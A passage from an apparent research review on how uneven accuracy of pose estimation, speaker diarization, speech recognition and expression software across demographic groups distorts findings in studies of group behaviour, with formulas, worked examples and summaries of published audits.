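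The measure also counts noise as movement. In the first six frames of Rittmann's calmer speaker, at 25 frames a second, the estimated position of the left wrist changes horizontal direction at every frame and travels about four times the distance between its start and end points. That looks more like an unsteady estimate than a gesture. If a program tracks someone less steadily, perhaps because they wear a dark sleeve against a dark background, that person will appear to gesture more. A smile detector that works badly on someone usually makes them look less expressive, so poor lighting could bias the two measures in opposite directions.

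Some pose estimation programs track joints more steadily than others. *MaskBench* (Riedel, Zafari and colleagues, 2025) compared seven pose estimators on four sets of videos, partly by how abruptly the estimated joints speed up and slow down. Pipelines that first separate the person from the background were the steadiest, especially when a human operator helped. The study compared programs and did not compare the people in the videos.

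### Whose joints the software finds

Errors are rarely broken down by demographic group because few datasets record the demographics of the people pictured. LaChance, Thong and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study in Fairness Evaluation*, surveyed 20 datasets for pose estimation and found that 17 had no demographic information. So they labelled 657 images from the most widely used one themselves and tested three programs on them. The scores below range from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the estimated joints are closer to the hand-marked ones.

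| Program | Lighter skin (600 images) | Darker skin (57) | Men (434) | Women (223) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPose | 79.3 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 78.2 |
| MoveNet | 77.1 | 77.4 | 77.9 | 75.9 |
| PoseNet | 56.8 | 47.0 | 55.3 | 57.1 |

OpenPose, which Hur and colleagues used in their classrooms, and MoveNet show almost no gap by skin tone. PoseNet has a large gap, but it is also by far the weakest program. These results are uncertain because there were only 57 images of darker-skinned people. When LaChance and colleagues repeatedly drew equal-sized samples from each group, the direction of the gap for OpenPose and MoveNet depended on which images they drew.

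In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) gathered 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, most of whom reported their own age, ancestry and skin tone. They tested existing programs on eight tasks, including pose estimation. Overall, older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry were more often among the groups for which the programs performed worst. The pattern varied by program and task, so it does not establish that pose estimation in particular works less well for these groups.

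Many pose programs find the people in a picture before they look for joints, and Xiang and colleagues' results on this first step suggest one cause of such variation. The programs were better at finding darker-skinned people in the new collection and lighter-skinned people in an older one. When Xiang and colleagues looked only at images in which most of the body was visible, the difference by skin tone was no longer significant. In a meeting, the table hides the lower half of people's bodies, so a finding of no significant difference in full-length photographs may not apply.

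Pose tests are also lenient by the standards of gesture research. Xiang and colleagues counted a joint as correct if the estimate fell within half a head's length of the true position. That is roughly ten centimetres, which is more than the head moves in a small nod or the hand moves in a flick.

*Automatic pose estimation in newborn infants* (Sotoodeh, Ossmy and colleagues, 2026) tested six pose-estimation programs on 22 home videos of eight babies, with different outfits, backgrounds, lighting and camera angles, and checked them against 2,640 hand-marked frames. RTMpose was the most accurate, and RTMpose, Sapiens and ViTPose held up best as conditions changed. OpenPose, still one of the most widely used programs in infant research, did worse than the newer ones. Developers train most of these programs on adults, who have different proportions and spend less time lying on their backs.

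There seem to be no published figures for much else, including pose accuracy by body size, by disability, or for adults in loose robes or headscarves. Xiang and colleagues collected height, weight and disability status, but to protect participants they released only summary totals, so outsiders cannot use the data to test a program. No one appears to have compared the accuracy of finished gesture measures, rather than joint positions, between groups. Accurate joint positions do not guarantee an accurate gesture measure. If a participant has a tremor, for example, a measure based on wrist movement will count the tremor as gesture even when the program locates the wrist perfectly. Whether the same gesture means the same thing in different cultures is a separate question.

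### Who spoke when

A typical diarization program finds the stretches of speech, cuts them into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers that characterises the voice, and groups pieces with similar numbers. It produces a timeline of when "speaker 1", "speaker 2" and so on spoke, and the researcher matches these labels to real people. Some newer systems use one network trained to do the whole job.

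The usual measure is the diarization error rate:

error rate = (missed speech + false alarms + speaker confusion) / total speaking time

A false alarm is a stretch the program marks as speech when nobody is talking, and confusion is speech credited to the wrong person. If a meeting contains 3,000 seconds of speech and the program makes 240 seconds of missed speech, 60 of false alarm and 90 of confusion, its errors total 390 seconds, a rate of 13 per cent. Missed speech reduces a speaker's recorded talking time, while confusion also adds to someone else's.

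Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diarization Models*, tested five systems that label who is speaking when, using 196.6 hours of telephone calls, meetings and broadcast or online recordings. The best, a commercial service called PyannoteAI, had an error rate of 11.2 per cent, and the best open one, DiariZen, had 13.3 per cent. The choice of system matters a good deal for groups. On recordings with four speakers, PyannoteAI's error rate was 10.1 per cent and Sortformer's was 21.3 per cent.

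Missed speech was the main problem, especially in meetings, where people talk over each other most. Overlapping speech made up about 16 per cent of the English meetings and 19 per cent of the Mandarin ones, compared with about 13 per cent of the phone calls. The missed stretches lasted about a third of a second on average, and most came at the beginning or end of a longer turn. Stretches of speech shorter than half a second accounted for less than 5 per cent of the errors.

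Programs that track who is speaking are likely to be more reliable for measuring how long people talk than for counting interruptions and signs of agreement. Very short turns take up little time, so a program can miss many of them and still have a low error rate when errors are measured by time. Interruptions also begin at the boundary between two speakers, where these programs are weakest.

### Voices or conversational habits

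A gap in diarization accuracy between two groups could come from their voices or from how they take turns. Seyfarth, Srinivasan and Kirchhoff, researchers at Amazon, found a way to separate the two in *Speaker-conversation factorial designs for diarization error analysis* (2021). They extracted the patterns of turns and pauses from real phone calls and filled them with other people's recorded speech, so that every pair of voices could be combined with every pattern.

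In the original American calls, the standard system had a median error rate of 3.5 per cent when two women were talking and 3.0 per cent when two men were. A version that cut speech into pieces of 0.75 seconds instead of 1.5 reversed the gap, with 3.8 per cent for women and 4.2 for men. In 45,000 remixed calls, the standard system did worse on conversations patterned on calls between two women, regardless of whose voices were used. The effect of the conversation pattern was nearly four times as large as the effect of the voices, though both were small.

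The difference between languages was larger. The standard system's median error rate was 12.9 per cent on Japanese calls and 6.5 per cent on American English ones. When speakers of six languages were remixed into the same conversations, the error rates for their voices differed by at most 0.7 points under any of the three systems. Changing the conversational patterns while keeping the same voices made the rates differ by up to 5 points, and the Japanese patterns were the hardest. Earlier work suggests that Japanese conversation has shorter gaps between turns and more brief signals from the listener, which would make a 1.5-second piece more likely to contain two voices and so harder to group by speaker.

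Seyfarth and colleagues conclude that more or better recordings cannot fix errors that come from the structure of conversations if a system does not learn that structure. This limits the readiness view, though newer systems that learn the whole task can in principle learn turn-taking too. Lanzendörfer and colleagues still found that PyannoteAI's error rate was 13.8 per cent for Japanese and 14.3 per cent for Spanish, against 6.6 per cent for English. They attribute such gaps to a shortage of labelled recordings. Their test cannot show whether the gaps come from that shortage or from the structure of conversations, because their English recordings included meetings and broadcasts while the Japanese and Spanish ones were all phone calls.

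Error rates also vary with turn-taking within a single accent. *Domain-Aware Speaker Diarization On African-Accented English* (Okocha, Ezema and Grant, 2025) tested eight systems on 29 open-topic conversations and 20 role-played medical consultations. The average error rate was 15 per cent for the conversations, where turns lasted about 31 seconds, and 33 per cent for the consultations, where they lasted about 3 seconds. Retraining one system on 68 hours of African-accented speech cut its error rate from 21.3 to 10.7 per cent. The reported rates for conversations and consultations each fell by exactly half, which is odd for separate measurements, so the size of the improvement needs confirming.

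Okocha and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matching recordings of other accents, so their study does not show that diarization works worse for African speakers. Comparing their error rates with those of Lanzendörfer and colleagues would not help, because only Okocha and colleagues counted small errors around changes of speaker.

Evidence on age is just as limited. *Exploring Speech Foundation Models for Speaker Diarization in Child-Adult Dyadic Interactions* (2024) reports no significant difference in error between boys and girls, and slightly lower error for children with stronger language skills, but does not compare children with adults. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) cites early evidence from a different task, identifying a person by voice, in which error rates were on average 49 per cent higher for women than for men. Diarization relies on similar numerical descriptions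 of voices, but only has to tell apart the few people in one recording.

No published tests seem to compare diarization errors by race or accent in otherwise matched recordings of groups. Seyfarth and colleagues' method would suit such a test, since it could put speakers with different accents into the same conversations. It would need to be extended to meetings, because their remixed calls had only two speakers, who never talked at the same time.

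## How uneven errors distort the results of a group study

An uneven error rate matters to a researcher when it changes a result. For a yes-or-no code, such as smiling or not smiling, researchers can calculate the change from the classifier's sensitivity and specificity.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

A classifier reports a smile either when someone smiles and it detects the smile, or when nobody smiles and it raises a false alarm. Detected smiles make up sensitivity × true rate of all the moments coded, and false alarms make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). The sum is what the study records:

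measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

For the nod detector described earlier, the formula gives 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.135, which matches the 135 nods it reported in 1,000 movements. Medical researchers have long had this problem with diagnostic tests. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and worked out how to correct it.

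Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, regroup the terms in a more revealing way:

measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

The last term is the minimum measured rate, which would occur if nobody ever smiled. Each percentage point added to the true rate raises the measured rate by less than a point. Classifiers therefore tend to overestimate the rates of rare behaviours and underestimate those of common ones.

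A study of city council meetings in the United States shows both effects. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2026) used a program to sort speakers into officials and members of the public. In a test on 1,761 speakers whom people had also labelled, the program recognised 78 per cent of the members of the public. The paper's figures imply that it also mistook about 6 per cent of the officials for members of the public. Members of the public were 39 per cent of these speakers, but the program's labels put them at 34 per cent. In the labelled meetings from Brockton, Massachusetts, they were only 17 per cent, which the same error rates would turn into 18 per cent. A true gap of 22 points between two places with these shares would shrink to 16. The paper's estimates allow for this error.

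### Errors of the same size for everyone

If a classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity for two groups, the floor disappears when the researcher subtracts one group's rate from the other's:

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

If a tool has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for both groups, the measured gap between them is 0.85 times the true gap. Groups that smile in 30 and 40 per cent of moments are measured at 30.5 and 39.0 per cent, so a gap of 10 percentage points becomes 8.5. The direction is right, but the study needs roughly 38 per cent more observations to have the same chance of detecting the gap.

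False alarms can distort ratios more than differences, because they inflate both rates. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation* gives an example with the same sensitivity and specificity, where an event happens to 10 per cent of one population and 5 per cent of another. The true ratio is 2, but the measured ratio is 1.46. A researcher counting a rare behaviour such as interruptions would report that one group does it about 1.5 times as often as the other, when the true figure is twice as often.

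### Errors of different sizes

Now let the sensitivity be 0.90 for group A and 0.70 for group B, with a specificity of 0.95 for both.

| True rate, A | True rate, B | Measured rate, A | Measured rate, B | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30.5% | 24.5% | A smiles more, though the groups are equal |
| 30% | 35% | 30.5% | 27.8% | A smiles more, though B really does |
| 30% | 40% | 30.5% | 31.0% | Almost no difference, though B smiles far more |

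Members of group B would have to smile in 39 per cent of moments to look as cheerful in the automated coding as members of group A who smile in 30 per cent. Sensitivity gaps this wide occur, for instance, between men and women in *CO-VADA*'s vocal-emotion tests. Ezema and colleagues also found uneven errors in recordings of tutors.

When two groups behave identically, the false difference between them is

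true rate × (sensitivity of A − sensitivity of B) + (1 − true rate) × (specificity of B − specificity of A)

For smiles in the example, the false difference is 0.30 × 0.20, or 6 percentage points. For rare behaviours, specificity matters much more. If people interrupt in 2 per cent of turns, a sensitivity gap of 0.20 creates a false difference of only 0.4 points, while a specificity gap of 0.05 creates one of 4.9 points, more than twice the true rate of interrupting. A laboratory that checks only how many real interruptions its software catches would miss the specificity gap.

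Collecting more data makes the false result look more convincing. With 1,000 independent moments from each group, a standard test would give a 6-point gap only about a 3 in 1,000 chance of arising by luck.

High overall accuracy is little protection either. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of 10,000 patient records in which a treatment raised the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The true effect was 1.0 on the scale that logistic regression uses. They then replaced the true outcomes with the labels of three imaginary coders:

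| Coder | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes at random | 85% | 0.62 |
| Misses more real cases among treated patients | 94% | 0.37 |
| Misses more real cases among untreated patients | 94% | 1.43 |

The least accurate coder gave the estimate closest to the truth. The other two would score about the same on a benchmark, but the estimated effect is about four times as large with one as with the other.

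### Shares of speaking time

Some measures, such as share of speaking time, are relative, so an error about one person can change everyone's result. If four people each speak for 10 minutes and the software misses 20 per cent of one person's speech, it records 8 minutes for that person and 38 minutes in all. That person's share falls from 25 to 21 per cent, and everyone else's rises to 26 per cent, although the software timed them correctly. If the software instead assigns the two missed minutes to a neighbour, the first person's share falls to 20 per cent and the neighbour's rises to 30 per cent.

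Missing 20 per cent of speech is realistic. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) reports that current tools missed between 11 and 39 per cent of the speech in clean meeting recordings. The highest figures are partly an artefact, because some tools label only the words they output and not the pauses between them. Missing a lot of speech does not in itself distort each person's share of the talking. If the software missed 20 per cent of everybody's speech, all four people would still have a 25 per cent share.

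Researchers often judge a group by how balanced these shares are. *FairTalk* (2025), which tests a tool for evening out participation in video calls, measures how far each person's share in a group of four departs from an ideal of 25 per cent. By that measure, the software's errors make the perfectly balanced group above appear about 8 points out of balance in total.

Putting a speaker in the wrong category can change a group's total speaking time even more than overlooking one. Officials accounted for about 83 per cent of the speaking time in the council meetings that Liu and colleagues labelled. If a program classifies an official who talks for 20 minutes as a member of the public, it adds as much to the public's total as it would remove by overlooking ten residents who speak for two minutes each.

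### Codes that involve two people

To code "A looks at B while B speaks", software has to detect A's gaze, identify B as its target and register that B is speaking. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the software catches 73 per cent of these moments (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, it catches 51 per cent, so a 10-point difference at each step becomes a 22-point difference in the share of moments caught.

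Errors may not be independent, however. Software that succeeds 80 per cent of the time at each of the three steps could catch as many as 80 per cent of the moments if the same dim minutes of video cause the failures at every step, or as few as 40 per cent if the failures never coincide.

In a mixed group, the result also depends on who is looking at whom. In the table, each step is assumed to succeed 90 per cent of the time for members of group 1 and 80 per cent for members of group 2. Success at the two gaze steps depends on the group of the person looking, and success at the speech step depends on the group of the person speaking. Everyone is assumed to actually look at every speaker equally often.

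| Person looking | Person speaking | Looks recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Group 1 | 73% |
| Group 1 | Group 2 | 65% |
| Group 2 | Group 1 | 58% |
| Group 2 | Group 2 | 51% |

Members of both groups appear to prefer listening to group 1. A researcher could easily mistake this for a difference in status.

Software that confuses two people can also make their behaviour look related. In *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing*, Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues (2025) studied day-long recordings from devices that young children wear. They compared two programs, the commercial LENA and the open-source Voice Type Classifier, with human coders on 6,638 clips of 15 seconds. Both programs attribute each utterance to the child, another child, a woman or a man. In the human coding, the amount the child vocalised in a clip was unrelated to the amount other children did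 (a correlation of −0.01). The correlation was 0.07 with LENA and 0.39 with the Voice Type Classifier.

Both programs often mistake one child for another, so one child's talk can raise the count for both. As Gautheron and colleagues point out, two measures can each agree well with human judgement and still be falsely correlated. A study of whether teammates match each other's energy would be vulnerable to the same error.

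### Errors that belong to a person

Random errors tend to cancel out over a long recording, but a participant's glasses, accent or dimly lit seat can cause the same error every time.

If a member of group B smiles in 30 per cent of moments, the software's estimate settles at 24.5 per cent, and a longer recording does not correct this bias. It only narrows the margin of error, from about 2.7 points either way after 1,000 independent moments to about 0.3 points after 100,000.

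Recording more people helps if the software's errors are unrelated to the groups being compared, because the people it reads badly will then tend to make up a similar share of each group. Group studies are often too small for this to work. In a study of 30 meetings with only five older participants, two who wear reflective glasses could determine what the study reports about older people. If the software generally reads older faces less accurately, recruiting more older participants will not remove the bias.

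### Mixed groups and uniform groups

Many researchers study whether diverse groups behave differently from uniform ones, and classifier errors can create a false difference between them. If everyone smiles in 30 per cent of moments and the software has the sensitivities given above, it will score each member of group A at 30.5 per cent and each member of group B at 24.5 per cent. Teammates' scores will then match in uniform teams but differ in mixed ones. A researcher who measures how alike teammates are would wrongly conclude that people in mixed teams are less in tune with each other.

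Similar voices can create the opposite problem. On the phone calls that Seyfarth and colleagues tested, the standard diarization system had a lower median error rate for a man and a woman talking (2.8 per cent) than for two men or two women. A version that cut speech into shorter pieces also did best on mixed pairs (2.7 per cent). But a third system did best on two men, and all these gaps are small.

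These errors would matter more on difficult recordings, because confusing two voices makes a conversation look more equal than it was. If one person does 70 per cent of the talking and the software credits 10 per cent of each person's speech to the other, the measured split is 66 to 34. If this happened mainly to same-sex pairs, mixed pairs would look more lopsided by comparison, and a study might report that men dominate conversations with women more than conversations with other men.

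Gautheron and colleagues found a similar distortion when they simulated the share of adult speech that comes from women. The measured share was least accurate when the true share was close to 0 or 100 per cent. In one day-long recording, LENA found fewer than 200 utterances by men, while the Voice Type Classifier found more than 2,000.

### Outcomes, causes and controls

Many studies go beyond comparing averages and fit a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with each of several other variables. The coded behaviour may be the outcome, a suspected cause, or a control variable that the researcher includes to compare otherwise similar cases. The same coding errors affect the results differently in each role.

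When the behaviour is the outcome, random errors in a numerical score only make the estimates less precise, while random errors in a yes-or-no code also shrink differences, as shown above. Errors related to an explanatory variable shift the result directly. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) derives the size of the shift for a study that compares two groups:

estimated difference = true difference + Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

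Here Z is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, ε is the classifier's error, Cov is the covariance (how far two quantities vary together) and Var is the variance. The friendliness classifier B described earlier had an average error of +0.6 for Group 1 and −0.6 for Group 2, so its errors average zero over the whole sample. But the covariance of Z and ε is 0.3 and the variance of Z is 0.25, so Group 1 comes out 1.2 points friendlier in the regression. Checking the average error across all participants would not have revealed this.

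In group recordings, errors can also depend on who else is in the room. Gautheron and colleagues asked whether children with siblings hear less speech from adults, but the software that labels the speakers sometimes mistakes a sibling's voice for an adult's. The Voice Type Classifier's labels showed no clear effect, while LENA's showed a reduction. After the researchers modelled each program's errors, both sets of labels indicated a reduction of about 20 per cent. Even if a program made this mistake equally often for every sibling, it could still bias the comparison, because only some of the children have siblings.

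Other studies treat the coded behaviour as the cause. *What metrics of participation balance predict outcomes of collaborative learning* (2024), for example, relates students' later test scores to how evenly they talk. Random errors in measuring a cause often make its effect look smaller, but Fong and Tyler, in *Machine Learning Predictions as Regression Covariates*, show that this is guaranteed only under strict conditions. The classifier's labels must be unrelated to the unexplained part of the outcome, and its errors must average zero and be unrelated to the other explanatory variables. Otherwise the bias can go in either direction. In their analysis of hostile political dialogue online, uncorrected labels would have led Fong and Tyler to the opposite conclusion.

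TeBlunthuis and colleagues simulated a classifier that was right 74 per cent of the time but tended to miss the behaviour where the outcome was high and falsely detect it where the outcome was low. These errors gave the estimated effect the wrong sign.

Uneven detection can also make something harmless look harmful. *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology* gives the example of a drug that has no effect on a disease. A separate risk factor doubles the chance of the disease, and medical records capture 90 per cent of drug use among people with that risk factor but only 50 per cent among everyone else. People with the risk factor are therefore overrepresented among the recorded users, and the drug appears to raise the risk of disease by 10 per cent. Similarly, if a study of meetings used a smile detector that worked better on young people, and younger teams performed better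 for reasons unrelated to smiling, smiling would seem to improve performance.

*Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains that measuring a yes-or-no cause with the same error rates for everyone weakens its estimated effect in an analysis of individuals, but exaggerates it in an analysis of group averages. Suppose a team's performance rises by 2 points for every 10-point increase in the share of time its members smile. A classifier with a shrinkage factor of 0.75 records those 10 points as 7.5, while performance still rises by 2, so the estimated gain is about 2.7 points for every 10. This assumes that each average covers enough moments for random errors to cancel out. With short recordings, the remaining noise pulls the estimate back towards zero.

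Errors in a control variable distort the estimated effects of other variables, even those measured perfectly. Suppose that men speak for 12 minutes on average in a meeting and women for 8, and that colleagues' ratings of a person's leadership rise by 0.1 for each minute spoken, with no separate effect of gender. Men's ratings will be 0.4 higher on average, and a regression that controls for true speaking time will correctly show no gender bias.

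If the software misses one minute of each woman's speech, it records that men speak for five minutes longer than women, instead of four. With each minute worth 0.1 in ratings, the regression predicts that men's ratings will be 0.5 higher. They are only 0.4 higher, so the ratings appear to be biased against men by 0.1. Random errors have the opposite effect. If they account for a fifth of the variation in measured speaking time among people of the same gender, the estimated value of a minute falls from 0.1 to 0.08. Controlling for speaking time then explains only 0.32 of the gap in ratings, and the remaining 0.08 looks like a bias in favour of men.

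### When uneven errors do little harm

Comparing a person with themselves removes much of the problem. If a member of group B smiles in 30 per cent of moments in one meeting and 40 per cent in the next, the software reports 24.5 and then 31.0 per cent. It understates the increase but gets the direction right. The difference in errors that makes group B look less cheerful than group A does not affect the comparison. Gautheron and colleagues likewise found that errors distorted estimates of how children's speech develops over time less than they distorted estimates of the effect of having siblings.

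Comparing a person's behaviour across meetings works only if the software detects it equally well each time. Gautheron and colleagues note that a classifier that always finds 50 per cent of events can be more useful than one that finds anywhere between 50 and 70 per cent, because a researcher can correct the steady classifier's count by doubling it. A new seat, camera or software version between meetings could change the detection rate, and a researcher could mistake this for a change in the person.

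The bias returns when a study compares how much two groups change. If a training course raised smiling from 30 to 40 per cent in both groups, the software would report a rise of 8.5 points for group A and 6.5 for group B, and the course would appear to have helped group B less.

Ratios within one person, such as visual dominance, can also cancel errors. If someone looks at a partner for 40 per cent of their speaking time and 60 per cent of their listening time, and the software detects 80 per cent of glances in both, it records 32 and 48 per cent. The ratio is the same, provided the software reports few false glances.

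Random assignment protects experiments in a similar way. If chance decides who joins which condition, each condition should contain about the same mix of people whom the software reads well and badly, so the errors will usually shrink an effect rather than create a false one. This protection fails if the treatment changes how well the software works. For example, an exercise that gets people talking more could raise the surprise scores from expression software, which tends to code open mouths as surprise.

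Errors at one step of the pipeline do not always reach the final measure. In the council meetings that Liu and colleagues studied, diarization error was 17 to 22 per cent in Brockton's noisier recordings and no more than 6.8 per cent elsewhere. Yet the program distinguished officials from the public with 91 per cent accuracy in Brockton, among the highest of any city, partly because it took a majority vote over several clips of each speaker. *Using Speech Technology for Quantifying Behavioral Characteristics in Peer-Led Team Learning Sessions* (2017) also found that speaking shares from a 21-minute student session remained meaningful despite diarization errors, though one session is limited evidence.

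An error whose direction is known can strengthen a finding. If the software misses a larger share of group B's smiles than of group A's, raises false alarms equally often for both groups, and still records more smiling in group B, the true difference is larger than the measured one.

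## Studies in which the bias reached the findings

The calculations above show what uneven errors could do to a result. To show that such errors changed a particular result, researchers must have people and software code the same recordings, then run the same analysis on both sets of codes. Few have done this. The clearest example comes from mathematics tutoring.

### A difference between tutors that nearly vanished

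In *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) worked with a non-profit that tutors ninth-grade pupils in American schools serving mostly low-income families. Groups of two to five pupils sit in a classroom while a tutor, usually a recent college graduate, teaches them over a video link. Whisper transcribes the tutor's speech, and a classifier searches the transcript for six "talk moves", ways of speaking that encourage pupils to reason together. One move is to press for reasoning, as when a tutor asks "Why could I argue that the slope should be increasing?" Another is to ask one pupil whether they agree with another. The tutors' coaches see the counts of these moves.

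The researchers used recordings of 34 tutors, 18 Black and 16 White. They matched 6,286 utterances by Black tutors with the same number by White tutors for length, background noise, and the tutors' pronouns and graduation year (a stand-in for age). Compared with human transcripts, Whisper's word error rate was 48 per cent for Black tutors and 39 per cent for White tutors. Whisper's repetition loops inflate both figures. A related measure that cannot exceed 100 per cent gave 31 and 24 per cent.

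Expert coders had labelled the talk moves in some of these sessions from the human transcripts. Ezema and colleagues matched 7,292 of the coded utterances, from 13 Black and 13 White tutors, and ran the classifier on both kinds of transcript. The table shows the share of utterances that contained a talk move.

| Source of the codes | Black tutors | White tutors | Gap in points | Adjusted odds ratio |
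|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders, human transcripts | 27.1% | 23.3% | 3.8 | 1.52 (p = 0.091) |
| Classifier, human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% | 3.3 | 1.56 (p = 0.017) |
| Classifier, Whisper transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% | 0.4 | 1.31 (p = 0.126) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that Black tutors were more likely to use a talk move, after allowing for the many utterances from each tutor.

Replacing the coders with the classifier did little harm. Replacing the human transcripts with Whisper's lost 21 per cent of the talk moves that the classifier had found for Black tutors and 11 per cent of those it had found for White tutors. This shrank the gap between the two groups from 3.8 points to 0.4, so a researcher who had only the Whisper transcripts would have reported that they taught in much the same way. Errors of equal size for both groups could not plausibly have shrunk the gap this much,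 because the classifier would have had to be barely better than guessing, and it was much better than that.

The original difference may have been smaller than the table suggests. The gap in the human coders' labels was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and it is based on only 26 people. If one tutor in a group of 13 used talk moves in half of their utterances instead of a quarter, the group's share would rise by about two percentage points. The adjusted odds ratio fell from 1.56 to 1.31, only part of the way to 1, and Ezema and colleagues did not test whether this drop was larger than chance would produce, because they analysed each kind of transcript separately. The evidence that the classifier made more mistakes on Black tutors is stronger. On Whisper's transcripts, the odds of a wrong label were 1.5 times as high for their utterances (p = 0.013), while on human transcripts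 the difference was not significant.

As in the 2020 audit of commercial recognisers, the cause seems to be the sound of the speech more than the choice of words. The researchers cut out 3,042 pairs of clips in which a Black and a White tutor said the same short phrase, and transcribed each clip separately. The word error rate was 58 per cent for Black tutors and 52 per cent for White tutors, both higher than before, probably because the recogniser had no surrounding words to use. Whisper dropped 21 per cent of the words in these phrases for Black tutors who used "he" and 15 per cent for White tutors who did. Among tutors who used "she", the figures were 19 and 18 per cent. The Black tutors' sentences were slightly easier for a language model to predict, so unusual wording does not explain the gap.

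### Two attempts at repair

Ezema and colleagues first tried retraining Whisper on about 8,000 utterances each from Black and White tutors. On the coded sessions, the word error rate fell from 44 to 35 per cent for Black tutors and from 32 to 28 per cent for White tutors. The rate for Black tutors was still 26 per cent higher than the rate for White tutors, down from 37 per cent higher before retraining. Most of the improvement came from fewer dropped and invented words.

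The classifier's F1 score on the new transcripts also rose from 0.51 to 0.58 for Black tutors and stayed at 0.54 for White tutors, but the odds of a wrong label were still 1.39 times as high for Black tutors as for White tutors (p = 0.053). The two measures can rank the groups differently because this F1 score weights rare and common talk moves equally.

The team kept the coded utterances out of the retraining but did not report excluding other speech by the same tutors, so Whisper may have learned some of the voices it was later tested on. They also reported the classifier's accuracy after the repair but no new count of talk moves, so it is unclear whether the lost difference came back.

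The second attempt kept Whisper unchanged and trained the classifier on both kinds of transcript to make it more robust to recognition errors. On Whisper's transcripts, the classifier's F1 score rose by 0.01 for Black tutors and fell by 0.03 for White tutors. The gap narrowed mainly because the classifier got worse for White tutors.

### What voices and faces added to interview scores

In *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) tested how bias builds up when a system combines several kinds of behaviour. They asked 733 people, mostly university students, to record answers to six interview questions for a managerial job. At least three trained raters judged how hireable each person seemed. The researchers then selected 262 men and 262 women whose average ratings were almost identical, so that any difference between the sexes in the automated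 scores would come from the software.

They trained separate models on what people said, how their voices sounded, and their facial expressions and movements, and a fourth on all three together.

| Input | Features | Agreement with raters | Agreement gap, women minus men | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 5,653 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Voice | 125 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Face and movement | 250 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
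| All three | 6,028 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Agreement is a rank correlation, where 1 means that the model ranked people in the same order as the raters. The selection ratio is calculated as if an employer picked the top-scoring tenth. It compares the share of each sex that would be picked, dividing the smaller share by the larger. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination. The raters' own scores would have given a ratio of 1.

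Adding voice and face data to the words raised agreement by only 0.01 but more than doubled the gap between women and men. The model that used faces and movement was the least accurate, had the largest gap, and was the only one that clearly failed the selection test.

The other differences are less certain. The combined model was more accurate for women in all 100 repeated runs, but every run used the same 524 people. In a fresh sample of that size, chance alone would typically shift such a gap by 0.07 to 0.09. Booth and colleagues warn that their runs understate how much the figures would vary in other studies. The selection ratio always divides the smaller share by the larger, so even picking 52 of these people at random would give an average ratio of about 0.82. The 0.76 for the combined model is therefore weak evidence of bias, while the 0.52 for faces and movement is much stronger.

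The researchers also tried removing the features that best revealed a person's gender, until a model could no longer predict it from the rest. This removed about a third of the word features, all but eight of the voice features and every visual one. The combined model's gap fell from 0.09 to zero, and its agreement with the raters fell from 0.46 to 0.38. An employer might accept lower agreement to close the gap, but a researcher could not use this method to study whether men and women behave differently, because it removes the behaviours on which they differ.

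Allison Koenecke, who led the 2020 speech audit, told Axios for *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) that many Fortune 100 companies use HireVue, a tool that transcribes and scores job applicants' recorded answers. HireVue's chief science officer, Mike Hudy, replied that its assessments help ensure that employers judge every candidate only on what is relevant to the job.

### Biased transcripts that left the scores alone

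Poor transcripts do not always damage the final measure. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) used two samples of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 cases, to compare men with women, White interviewees with people of colour, and people who had learned English as a second language with those who had not. The commercial recognisers were significantly biased in nearly all of these comparisons. The researchers then trained and tested scoring models on a human transcript and on the output of four recognisers. The transcription bias did not lead to meaningful bias in the scores, either in how well the scores matched human ratings or in the average difference between groups.

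The tutoring study's results may differ from those of Hickman and colleagues for two reasons. The tutoring classifier was trained on clean human transcripts but applied to Whisper's, whereas Hickman and colleagues trained each model on the kind of transcript it would later score. Also, an interview score draws on several minutes of speech, so a few lost words matter little, while losing a single "why" can make a classifier miss a talk move. The second reason is probably more important, since adding Whisper's transcripts to the tutoring classifier's training data helped so little. If so, transcription errors are less of a problem for studies that rate whole conversations than for those that code each utterance.

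Gordon and Wais (2025), in *Accuracy of Speech-to-Text Transcription in a Digital Cognitive Assessment for Older Adults*, tested memory and verbal fluency by recording 223 people as they recalled word lists and named animals to an iPad. Apple's recogniser missed some of the words, which lowered the average score on every task. But the automatic and hand-corrected scores correlated at 0.93 or higher on five of the six tasks, and the errors were too small to make a practical difference to standardised scores, which compare each person with others of similar background. Conditions were favourable for the recogniser, because all participants were fluent in English, the experimenters told them to speak clearly and leave out extra words, and the program accounted for common mishearings of the listed words, such as "swirl" for "squirrel".

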